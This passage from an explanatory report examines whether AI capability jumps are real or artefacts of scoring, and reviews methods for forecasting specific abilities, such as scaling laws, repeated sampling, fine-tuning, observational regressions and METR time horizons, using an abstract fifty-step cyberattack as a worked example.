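| 0.99 | 99 | 95 | 61 |

For a 50-token answer, raising *p*, the probability of getting each token right, from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the exact-match score from 0.5 percent to 61 percent. A graph of *p* would show a modest gain.

Small tests and a shortage of large models can also make the rise look sharper. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent will usually score zero on a 200-question test, so small models seem to have no ability at all. And if developers train only a few large models, the graph may show the two ends of the curve but not the steep part between them.

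Multiple-choice questions can have the same effect for a different reason. A model normally scores a point if it assigns the correct option the highest probability. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 0.40 to 0.49 still scores zero, but at 0.51 it gets full marks.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. A model that makes a mistake early in a calculation is likely to make more. They use the formula to show the general shape of the curve.

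### Three tests of the argument

The researchers first gave four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, problems in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answer had four or five digits, the share of exactly correct answers jumped with model size. The models improved smoothly when the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to correct an answer. The researchers also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Some earlier scores of zero therefore reflected accuracy that was too low for a short test to detect.

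A rough calculation from the scores published by Brown and colleagues suggests that exact match explains much, but not all, of GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition. If an answer has three digits, the cube root of the exact-match score gives the accuracy per digit. This is 13, 18, 21, 44 and 93 percent for the models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. These figures rise much more gradually than the exact-match scores, which stay below 1 percent for the three smallest models. But the fivefold increase in size from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters adds only 3 points, and the next doubling adds 23. It is hard to see a single steady trend in these figures, though the calculation is crude because it treats the digits as independent and many of the sums have four digits.

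In their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues checked which scores had produced the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable score. Over 92 percent of the cases in a hand-made list used either exact match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. This is some evidence that the scores produced the jumps, but its strength depends on what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use these two scores. If most tasks use them, most cases of emergence will involve them whatever causes the jumps.

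The researchers also rescored tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped, replacing the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer. The jumps disappeared. They also warned that some jumps would probably appear by chance, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks and about 40 scores, and developers had tested about 10 families of models on it, which allows up to 88,000 combinations.

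In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create emergence on purpose in image models, where researchers had not reported it. They trained several kinds of small image network and chose scores that would make abilities seem to appear suddenly. One kind compressed and reconstructed photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the network grew. But when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Another kind classified handwritten characters. Its accuracy rose gradually with size, but seemed to jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a set right.

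These tests show that the choice of score can produce a jump, and did in some published cases. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't show that every jump has this cause. They could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, because the companies had not made those models available. A news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, went further, suggesting that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed".

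### Where the two sides agree

Wei and colleagues had already reported much of the same evidence in 2022. For six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they plotted the loss on the correct answers as well as the usual scores. LaMDA models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to chance, but their loss kept improving as the models got larger. So both groups accept that some measures improve before the score does.

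But Wei and colleagues could not use the smooth loss to predict when the scores would rise. On the multiple-choice tasks, larger models had a lower loss on the correct option, but their loss on the wrong options fell too. The two losses diverged only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose there. Below that scale, a forecaster who tracked only the loss on the correct option would have seen steady progress in models that were no better at choosing it.

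Partial credit did not remove every jump either. On three tasks that required a written answer, Wei and colleagues tried all the scores BIG-Bench provided, including some that give credit for partly correct answers, and the jump remained under each. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some partial-credit scores can also change abruptly. BLEU, for example, gives credit for matching runs of words, and it can drop steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

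In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei later wrote that the arguments that emergence is a mirage do not "convincingly debunk" it. He added that nobody has tested every possible task, so nobody knows the full range of abilities that have already appeared. This problem would remain even if every ability improved smoothly.

### Thresholds that survive a smoother score

The most direct reply to Schaeffer and colleagues came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared each model's overall loss with its scores on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of training text.

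On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Two of these sets were exams, the English MMLU and a Chinese equivalent, and the other two were school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. For the exams, the threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a smooth measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option.

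The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Du and colleagues showed that this can be misleading. Suppose each of four options is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100 percent has a Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better, while a model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75. Neither model knows anything about the answers, so the improvement comes entirely from dropping unjustified confidence. Du and colleagues suspected something similar in the BIG-Bench results. On their reading of the scores, only the largest LaMDA model did better than giving every option equal probability on the four tasks where the jump had supposedly disappeared.

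This is good evidence that some thresholds do not come from an all-or-nothing score. The mathematics results are less conclusive than the exam results, because the researchers applied the smoother measures only to the exams. Part of the exam threshold may also come from models learning the answer format. Other researchers found that MMLU scores jump when a model learns to answer in the multiple-choice format, so a model may know some of the material before its score rises.

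If forecasters knew a loss threshold in advance, they could use a scaling law to calculate the compute needed to reach it. But Du and colleagues found theirs by training models past it. None of their 28 smaller models, each trained on up to 500 billion tokens, did much better than chance on the four sets, so those models alone would not have revealed the threshold. Their threshold of 2.2 also applies only to their mixture of text and their tokenizer.

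### Sudden learning inside a model

Researchers who study what happens inside a model during training offer another reply. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it uses when predicting the next one. Two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated pattern. The first marks each token with the token that came before it. The second, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned the "Plaine des Jarres" and "Plaine" appears again, the induction head makes "des" more likely.

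"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and at the same time the model became much better at using earlier text to predict what came next. The measure of this improvement was the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens, which is smooth, so exact-match scoring could not have caused the jump. When the models' design was changed so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. The causal evidence was strong for small models, but the evidence for large ones was mostly correlational.

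This abrupt change shows that models can learn suddenly, but not that large models gain dangerous abilities without notice. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), the change came after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion, so it would have passed this point in the first 2 percent of training. The change also happens in very small models, where anyone can study it, whereas forecasters are mainly concerned about abilities that first appear in the largest model anyone has trained.

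Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) connect sudden learning to model size in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models of five sizes, each available in ten versions that began from different random numbers, with copies saved at many stages of training. In one task, the model had to detect a repeating sequence and give the next token. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. Some of the smallest never learned it, but all ten versions with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did.

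The jump coincided with new attention patterns. When the researchers copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the version of the model from just before it, the earlier version gained most of the ability. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the patterns helped produce the ability. But the models are tiny and the main tests each used a single example, so the results may not apply to an ability that depends on many skills at once.

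Hong and Hong found a similar transition in a model with only 3.6 million parameters trained on Shakespeare. Partway through training, its output changed from fragments to real words, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small model and because the researchers picked statistics to reveal such a change, and the choice of score can make a jump appear as well as disappear.

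### The part that luck plays

Before training a model, developers set its parameters to random numbers and shuffle the training data. A number called the seed determines these random values and the order of the data. Large training runs are expensive, so a company usually trains only one model of each size and does not find out what a different seed would have produced.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random seeds. In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two distinct groups, one that had mostly learned to add longer numbers and one that had mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see either a sudden jump or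 a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

Suppose 10 percent of runs succeed at one model size, 40 percent at the next and 70 percent at the one after that. The chance of success rises by 30 points each time, but with one run at each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by a success.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model. They took a 500-million-parameter model, replaced its last layer with random numbers, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some runs scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. A model three times as large learned the format every time. The smaller model's runs still fell into two groups when the researchers measured loss, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created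 the split.

Each model in these experiments either had the skill or lacked it, so the jumps were not just an effect of the score. But the skill did not appear at a fixed model size, so a threshold read from a single series of models could be partly due to chance. The experiments used small or partly retrained models, and nobody has repeated them with dozens of full-sized frontier models. If the finding applies to those, even the company training the next model could sometimes predict only the probability that it will have a given skill.

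*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes uncertainty about risks at the frontier of AI capabilities as high, though this refers to frontier risks in general rather than emergence specifically. The evidence so far suggests that all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates many jumps and creates some, but that models also learn some skills abruptly.

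### When a smooth curve gives warning

A smooth curve can provide warning only if analysts chose the measure before the ability arrived, as Grabo's analysts chose their indicators. BIG-Bench has about 40 scores, so it is fairly easy to find one afterwards that had been improving all along. It is hard to tell in advance which improving scores will be followed by a new ability. A model's Brier score, for example, can improve merely because the model is becoming less confident in its guesses.

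Forecasters also need to know how the measure relates to success at the whole task. For addition this is fairly simple, because a model that gets each digit right with probability *p* gets an *L*-digit answer right with probability of about *p*^L. For most dangerous tasks, nobody has such a formula. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend smooth scores for forecasting, or very large tests where the score has to be all-or-nothing. But someone who understands the task has to design a smooth score for a break-in or for making a virus.

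The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters for judging danger. A thief gains nothing from a bank transfer if one of the ten digits in the account number is wrong, and an attack on a power grid that fails at the last stage may not cause a blackout. If harm requires completing the whole task, it can rise as sharply as the exact-match score, even if the model's individual skills improve smoothly.

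### A fifty-step attack and two observers

Suppose a cyberattack has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and each new generation of models halves the failure rate per step. Ann tracks progress by scoring the individual steps, while Ben runs the whole attack 100 times with each model and counts how often it works.

| Generation | Ann: steps that succeed (%) | Ben: attacks expected to succeed (%) |
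|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 95 | 8 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 28 |
| 5 | 98.75 | 53 |

Ben will almost certainly see no successes with the first generation, and he has a 60 percent chance of seeing none with the second. He may then conclude that the models cannot do the task, even though the next generation will succeed 8 percent of the time.

Ann sees progress from the start, but she can easily misread it. Her score rises by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, so progress seems to be levelling off just as the attack starts to work. She can forecast better if she knows that the attack has 50 steps. With that many steps, it succeeds half the time when the failure rate per step is about 1.4 percent. The rate is 10 percent at the second generation and takes almost three more halvings to reach 1.4 percent, so she can warn Ben nearly three generations ahead. She doesn't need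 an exact count of the steps, because her forecast is wrong by only one generation if there are really 25 or 100.

Under these assumptions, which are generous, Ann can give the kind of specific warning described in the strong version of the argument.

Attackers may not need a high success rate. At the second generation, a criminal who tries the attack on 1,000 companies can expect about five successes, even though Ben's test may well show nothing. Ben's score is the right one for this purpose, but he needs a far larger test.

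Attackers may also be able to retry. If a second attempt at a failed step is as likely to work as the first, and failures have no other consequences, one retry raises a step's success rate from 90 percent to 99 percent. The success rate of the whole attack then rises from 0.5 percent to 61 percent without any change to the model. A better program for running the model could cause that jump overnight, and neither observer would predict it from a graph of model generations. But a failed step might alert the victim and end the attack, so retries could be useless.

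The steps are also unlikely to be equally hard. Suppose a model succeeds at 49 of them 99 percent of the time and at the remaining one only 1 percent of the time. The average is 97 percent, and if Ann applies the formula to it, she will expect the attack to work 22 percent of the time. It actually works 0.6 percent of the time, so she raises a false alarm. But the model is already dangerous if a skilled criminal can do the hard step personally, because the attack would then work 61 percent of the time.

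Suppose the next model succeeds at the hard step 90 percent of the time. Ann's average rises by less than 2 points, while the attack's success rate goes from 0.6 percent to 55 percent. To get any warning, she would have to score each step separately and watch the worst one. If the model learns that step as abruptly as the Pythia models learned to continue a repeated sequence, even that step's score could stay close to zero until a model can already carry out the attack.

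## Methods for forecasting a particular ability before it appears

Ann could forecast the fifty-step attack because she had a score for every step and knew how the steps combined. Researchers seldom have either for a real ability, so they have looked for other ways to predict a model's score on a task from its compute or loss. Several of these methods work, but mostly for short extrapolations.

### From compute to loss to a task score

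The most common approach has two steps. The forecaster uses a scaling law to work out the next model's loss from its compute, then uses a second formula, fitted to smaller models, to turn that loss into a score. A typical second formula is

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants that differ from task to task. Researchers call this a linear law, because the score forms a straight line when plotted against e^(c × loss).

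Suppose that a = 400, b = 10 and c = −1 fit the smaller models. A model with a loss of 3.0 then scores 30 percent, and one with a loss of 2.5 scores 43 percent. If the scaling law predicts a loss of 2.0 for the next model, its forecast score is 64 percent. Any error in the predicted loss carries over into the forecast score. The two versions of the Chinchilla formula predict losses that differ by about 0.09 at Grok 4's compute, and an error of that size would move this forecast by 5 percentage points.

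The second step is less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores closely followed a linear law on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, were too noisy to show a clear trend, or showed no trend at all.

Small changes in the set-up could also alter the trend. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure every model's loss on the same text, and there is no obvious choice. The researchers tested models trained on two collections, RedPajama and C4, on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the order reversed when it was measured on computer code. The researchers also compared ten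 tasks that two research groups had both used. On one, Commonsense QA, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different model designs and different numbers of answer options.

The 39 percent comes from one set of tasks, and some of the tasks that failed the test did improve with scale, but along a curve that is hard to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues also say that better techniques may solve the problem, as they did for training neural networks, which was once notoriously difficult. For now, a forecaster has to check that a scaling law holds for a task before relying on it, and that check requires models that can already do some of the task.

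Average performance across many benchmarks is easier to predict than a particular ability. The study that supplied the 46 tasks had reported clearer trends when it combined dozens of benchmarks. This supports the weak version of the argument, which depends only on predicting the general direction, but it doesn't help an official who wants to know about one ability.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

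Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found where forecasts of these scores fail. They tested five families of public models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely several scores followed training compute.

One measure is the probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, this probability followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. When the measure was the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, the correlation was that close for only 40 percent of questions. The percentage fell further when these shares were converted to right-or-wrong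 marks.

A model's mark on a multiple-choice question depends partly on how it divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose it assigns a 40 percent probability to the right answer on a question with four options. If it divides the remaining 60 percent equally, each wrong option gets 20 percent and the model is marked right. If it gives 50 percent to one wrong option, it is marked wrong. A forecaster who predicted the 40 percent exactly would still not know whether the model would be marked right.

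These differences do not cancel out over a long test. A model that assigned the right answer a 40 percent probability on each of 1,000 questions could score anything from zero to 100 percent, depending on how it divided the remaining probability among the wrong answers. The Brier score, which Schaeffer had used a year earlier to smooth out apparent jumps, did not restore the link with compute either, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

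Forecasting a multiple-choice score requires predicting the probability a model will assign to every wrong option on every question. That may be possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow. But among models that assigned the same probability to the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The problem does not arise when a model has to write a working program or carry out a task, because it is not choosing from a list.

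### Counting very rare successes

Forecasters can also look for an early sign of the ability in models that still appear to lack it. The simplest method is to let a weak model try many more times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues gave each model up to 100,000 attempts at a question and stopped after the first or second success. If the first success comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000. Ben ran the fifty-step attack 100 times with each model, but he would have needed about 70,000 runs to expect one success from the first generation.

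The researchers then assumed that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls as a power law when models grow. The success rate should therefore follow

success rate = e^(−c / N^a)

where N is the number of parameters, and c and a are constants for the task. Suppose a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and each doubling in size reduces c / N^a by a fifth. The success rate is 0.3 percent after three doublings, 0.9 percent after four and 14 percent after eight. A 200-question test would probably show nothing until the third or fourth doubling, but repeated sampling would reveal the trend from the start.

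Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, the programming test that OpenAI used in its GPT-4 forecast, they predicted 5.987 percent and the model scored 5.990 percent. Their other three forecasts missed by about 2, 3 and 19 percent of the actual score. The larger model used about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest of the smaller ones, an increase that takes seven months if compute grows fivefold a year.

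The formula failed on a set of eight tasks built around unusual patterns. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows. The researchers could not predict these curves, but they could fit them afterwards by assuming that a model contains two separate mechanisms for the task and that the better one takes over as the model grows. On the other three tasks, some of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. In cases like these, a forecast from small models would be too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

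GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show that a forecast can depend heavily on which models the forecaster has. The formula predicts about 3 percent for the largest model if we fit it to the published scores of the models with 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and 82 percent if we fit it to those of the models with 6.7 and 13 billion. The largest model actually scored 80 percent. The second forecast's accuracy is partly luck, since it rests on two points and one of them represents only eighteen correct answers.

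Repeated sampling also requires a computer to check every attempt, which is easy for a sum but hard for a plan to make a virus. It doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses hide small improvements.

A related method estimates how often a finished model will do something rare once many people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* because developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users may send billions a day. Each query has some probability of producing a harmful response, and most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

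The researchers used extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They took the ten riskiest queries in a test and fitted a line that relates a query's risk to its rarity. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the behaviour 0.1 percent of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 1 percent of the time. Then −ln *p*, where *p* is that probability, falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The researchers assumed that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would therefore produce the behaviour about 5 percent of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13 percent.

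When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, and about a third were too low. They tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had measured. These queries were always of the same type, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails. The method also cannot predict what the next model will do, because it applies to one fixed model. It is useful for the criminal who tries an attack on 1,000 companies, because it estimates what a small test would miss.

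### Bringing the jump forward

Instead of giving a weak model more attempts, researchers can train it on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that after fine-tuning, scores begin to rise in weaker models than they otherwise would. The more examples the researchers used for fine-tuning, the earlier the rise came. They fitted the formula

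E = k × (log D)^a + C

where E is the loss at which scores start to rise, D is the number of examples, and k, a and C are constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is a forecast of when an ordinary model, without fine-tuning, will begin to do the task.

They fitted the formula to versions of a public 3-billion-parameter model saved at different stages of training, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how far ahead the method worked on four tests, with the equivalent in months assuming training compute grows fivefold a year.

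| Test | Compute ahead | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 10 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 5 |

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. Under the 2020 power law, an error of 0.1 at a loss of about 2 is equivalent to a factor of about 2.7 in compute, or seven months, so a successful forecast could still be months out. When they used all the 3-billion-parameter versions, their forecasts were well inside the limit. But when they left out some of the later versions on GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed, even though forecasts that left out fewer and more versions succeeded.

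They also tried the method on APPS, a harder test made up of programming problems. Meta's Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of them. The method predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Checking this prediction would require training such a model.

Eleven months' warning would be useful to governments, but the method has not been shown to work on the abilities they would worry about. Snell and colleagues point out that a thousandfold extrapolation, like OpenAI's for GPT-4's coding, has worked only for abilities that smaller models already showed. They also suspect that fine-tuning may help less when a task combines many different skills, as the work of AI agents often does. Using the method on a dangerous ability would also be awkward in practice, because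 someone would have to collect examples of the ability and train models to do it.

A safer substitute might be an easier task that tends to improve before the dangerous one does. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes research that used such proxy tasks and found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, though not entirely unpredictable. But the proxy has to track the dangerous ability, and forecasters can check that only for abilities some model already has.

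### Forecasts from other models' scores

Outsiders rarely have a series of models trained in the same way, but they can use the published scores of many different models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected results on ordinary benchmarks for 77 public models from 21 families. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, so three summary numbers captured about 97 percent of the variation in scores. The most important was close to an average of all the scores, and the other two gave more weight to reasoning and programming. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these numbers to a model's score on another task.

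The researchers fitted the curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. With dozens of models instead of the usual handful, scores that had seemed to jump followed steep but smooth curves. From models that did only slightly better than chance, they could often predict where scores would start to rise sharply. Forecasts from training compute were much worse, probably because some developers get far more capable models from the same compute than others.

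The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024, before they could know the results, and tested them four months later on 20 new models. The forecasts held up, even for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times the compute cutoff for most of the models used to fit the formulas. In a separate test, the researchers predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from weaker models' results.

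This is impressive but not quite a forecast, because Ruan and colleagues predicted a new model's score on the task from that model's own scores on ordinary benchmarks. Their method can show how good a model must be in general before it can do a particular thing. To attach a date, a forecaster also has to predict when models will be that good, either by extending benchmark curves or from compute. Within a single family of models, the main summary number rose steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, so a developer could predict the date more easily than an outsider.

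In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used compute to directly predict the best score that developers can realistically get after fine-tuning and other later training. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations of public models and more than 2,000 of their own. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve of score against compute that 98 percent of models should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the curve was at 83 percent for following instructions and 54 percent for a set of hard mathematics problems.

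The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period, usually three months, and checked it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. The average error over all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped somewhat. They compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered. The results therefore show that the curves stay valid for a few months, but not whether they extend to larger models.

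Mathematics was the main exception, because the best scores for a given amount of compute kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach at the start and end of their data. It rose from 3 to 94 percent on the hard mathematics problems, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. A forecast that treated the early mathematics curve as a limit on small models would have been far too low. The researchers acknowledge that a new way of training could move the other curves too. Forecasters using this method would find out only when new models exceeded the old curve.

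### An alarm during training

The earliest sign of an ability may appear inside the model. Howe (2026) tested this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* using induction heads, which can form only after a simpler attention head that looks at the preceding token has formed. Howe scored this simpler head throughout training and raised an alarm when the score passed a fixed threshold.

Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. The ability appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15 percent of training. The alarm also predicted almost correctly the order in which the runs would gain the ability. The loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. Howe then tested the rule, without further changes, on new models. The ability appeared within the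 predicted 300-step window in all ten runs with a wider network and in nine of ten with a different artificial language.

Most studies of early signs don't check for false alarms. Howe tested for them in 33 runs where the ability could not develop, either because the training data contained no repetition or because the network had only one layer. At first there were none. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the preceding token was useful for a different reason, and this produced false alarms in all ten runs where the ability was blocked. They disappeared when Howe also required a second sign at the same time, which was a slight improvement at copying repeated text.

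The timing rule failed in another experiment. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far training adjusts the parameters at each step, made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.3 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the ability usually appeared at about 1.19 times the number of steps taken to reach the alarm. This new rule worked in all five further runs, but nobody knows why the ratio should be 1.19 or whether it would differ for another ability.

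This is the most carefully tested warning in this area, but also the furthest from practical use. It concerns one well-understood ability in models small enough to train on a single graphics card. Howe lists "frontier applicability" as not established, because nobody knows the precursors of most worrying abilities. Frontier developers also train each large model only once, so they have no collection of blocked runs on which to measure false alarms. If an ability appeared at the end of a 90-day training run, an alarm at the same ratio would come only about two weeks earlier. A developer could use that time to stop the run or tighten security, but a government could do little.

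### Who can use these methods

Fitting regressions to public scores is the only one of these methods that requires no access to the models. With an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, outsiders can also do the repeated sampling and the fine-tuning. Both work best with a series of related models or versions saved during training, which some open developers publish. With a closed model, outsiders can usually only send paid queries, which are enough to estimate rare behaviour in the current model but not to predict the next one.

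The two-step method requires a forecast of the next model's loss, which the public has only if the company publishes one. Howe's alarm requires someone to look inside the model while it trains. The developer can use all of these methods, and only the developer can apply most of them to the next frontier model. For everyone else, premise 3 depends largely on open models resembling closed ones, or on companies sharing what they expect.

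Even a developer can use these methods only after naming the ability and finding a test for it. Repeated sampling requires a task to repeat, fine-tuning requires examples, and the regressions require some models that have already begun to succeed. Nobody could have used these methods to predict that GPT-3 would write Python without first thinking to test smaller models on Python.

This matters less for dangers that people already worry about. Someone can today write a test for breaking into computers and track its steps as Ann did. If performance on those steps improves in a regular pattern, a warning several months ahead looks feasible, at least for the parts that a computer can check. For an ability that nobody has thought of, the first sign is more likely to come from a user, as when someone found that GPT-3 could build websites.

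## Benchmark curves and how far they can be extended

Premise 4 proposes projecting future benchmark scores from past ones, which requires a score that keeps measuring the same thing for years. Most benchmarks don't last that long, because new models soon get nearly every question right. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Epoch AI have each designed a longer-lasting measure.

### How METR measures a time horizon

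A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure because existing benchmarks could not compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in the version of the task set that METR used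 until mid-2026. For 29 percent of them, METR had no valid human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

For each model, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the probability of success, *p*, to the time *t* that people need:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = a − b × log₂ *t*

The constants *a* and *b* come from the model's results. The 50 percent horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 0.5, and the 80 percent horizon is the value at which *p* is 0.8. If *b* is 0.6 and the 50 percent horizon is five hours, the model succeeds at about 35 percent of ten-hour tasks, and its 80 percent horizon is one hour.

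A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours. Agents usually work several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

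### How Epoch AI puts many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines ordinary benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which assumes that every score follows one formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The method estimates all three values by finding the best fit to all the known scores together. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

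Models that took several tests make it possible to compare models that took different ones. Suppose one model took only an easy test and a much later one took only a hard test. If a third model scored 90 percent on the easy test and 20 percent on the hard one, researchers can use its scores to estimate how far apart the tests are in difficulty, and therefore how far apart the first two models are in capability.

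The units have no meaning of their own, but Ho and colleagues found that they track time horizons well. Their conversion is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-4's capability score of 1.60 converts to a time horizon of 3.8 minutes, compared with METR's own estimate of about 4 minutes. GPT-5's score of 2.65 converts to three hours, somewhat above METR's estimate.

A single number doesn't show what a model is especially good or bad at, though. Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability implied and worse on a test that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite. The index could therefore stay on its trend while one dangerous skill improved faster.

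### How lead time depends on the slope

Suppose the best model has a five-hour horizon, and an official worries about models that can do 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work. That is five doublings away (5 × 2⁵ = 160). If the horizon doubles every seven months, the official has 35 months. If it doubles every four months, the official has 20. A security programme that takes two years would finish eleven months before such models arrive in the first case and four months after in the second.

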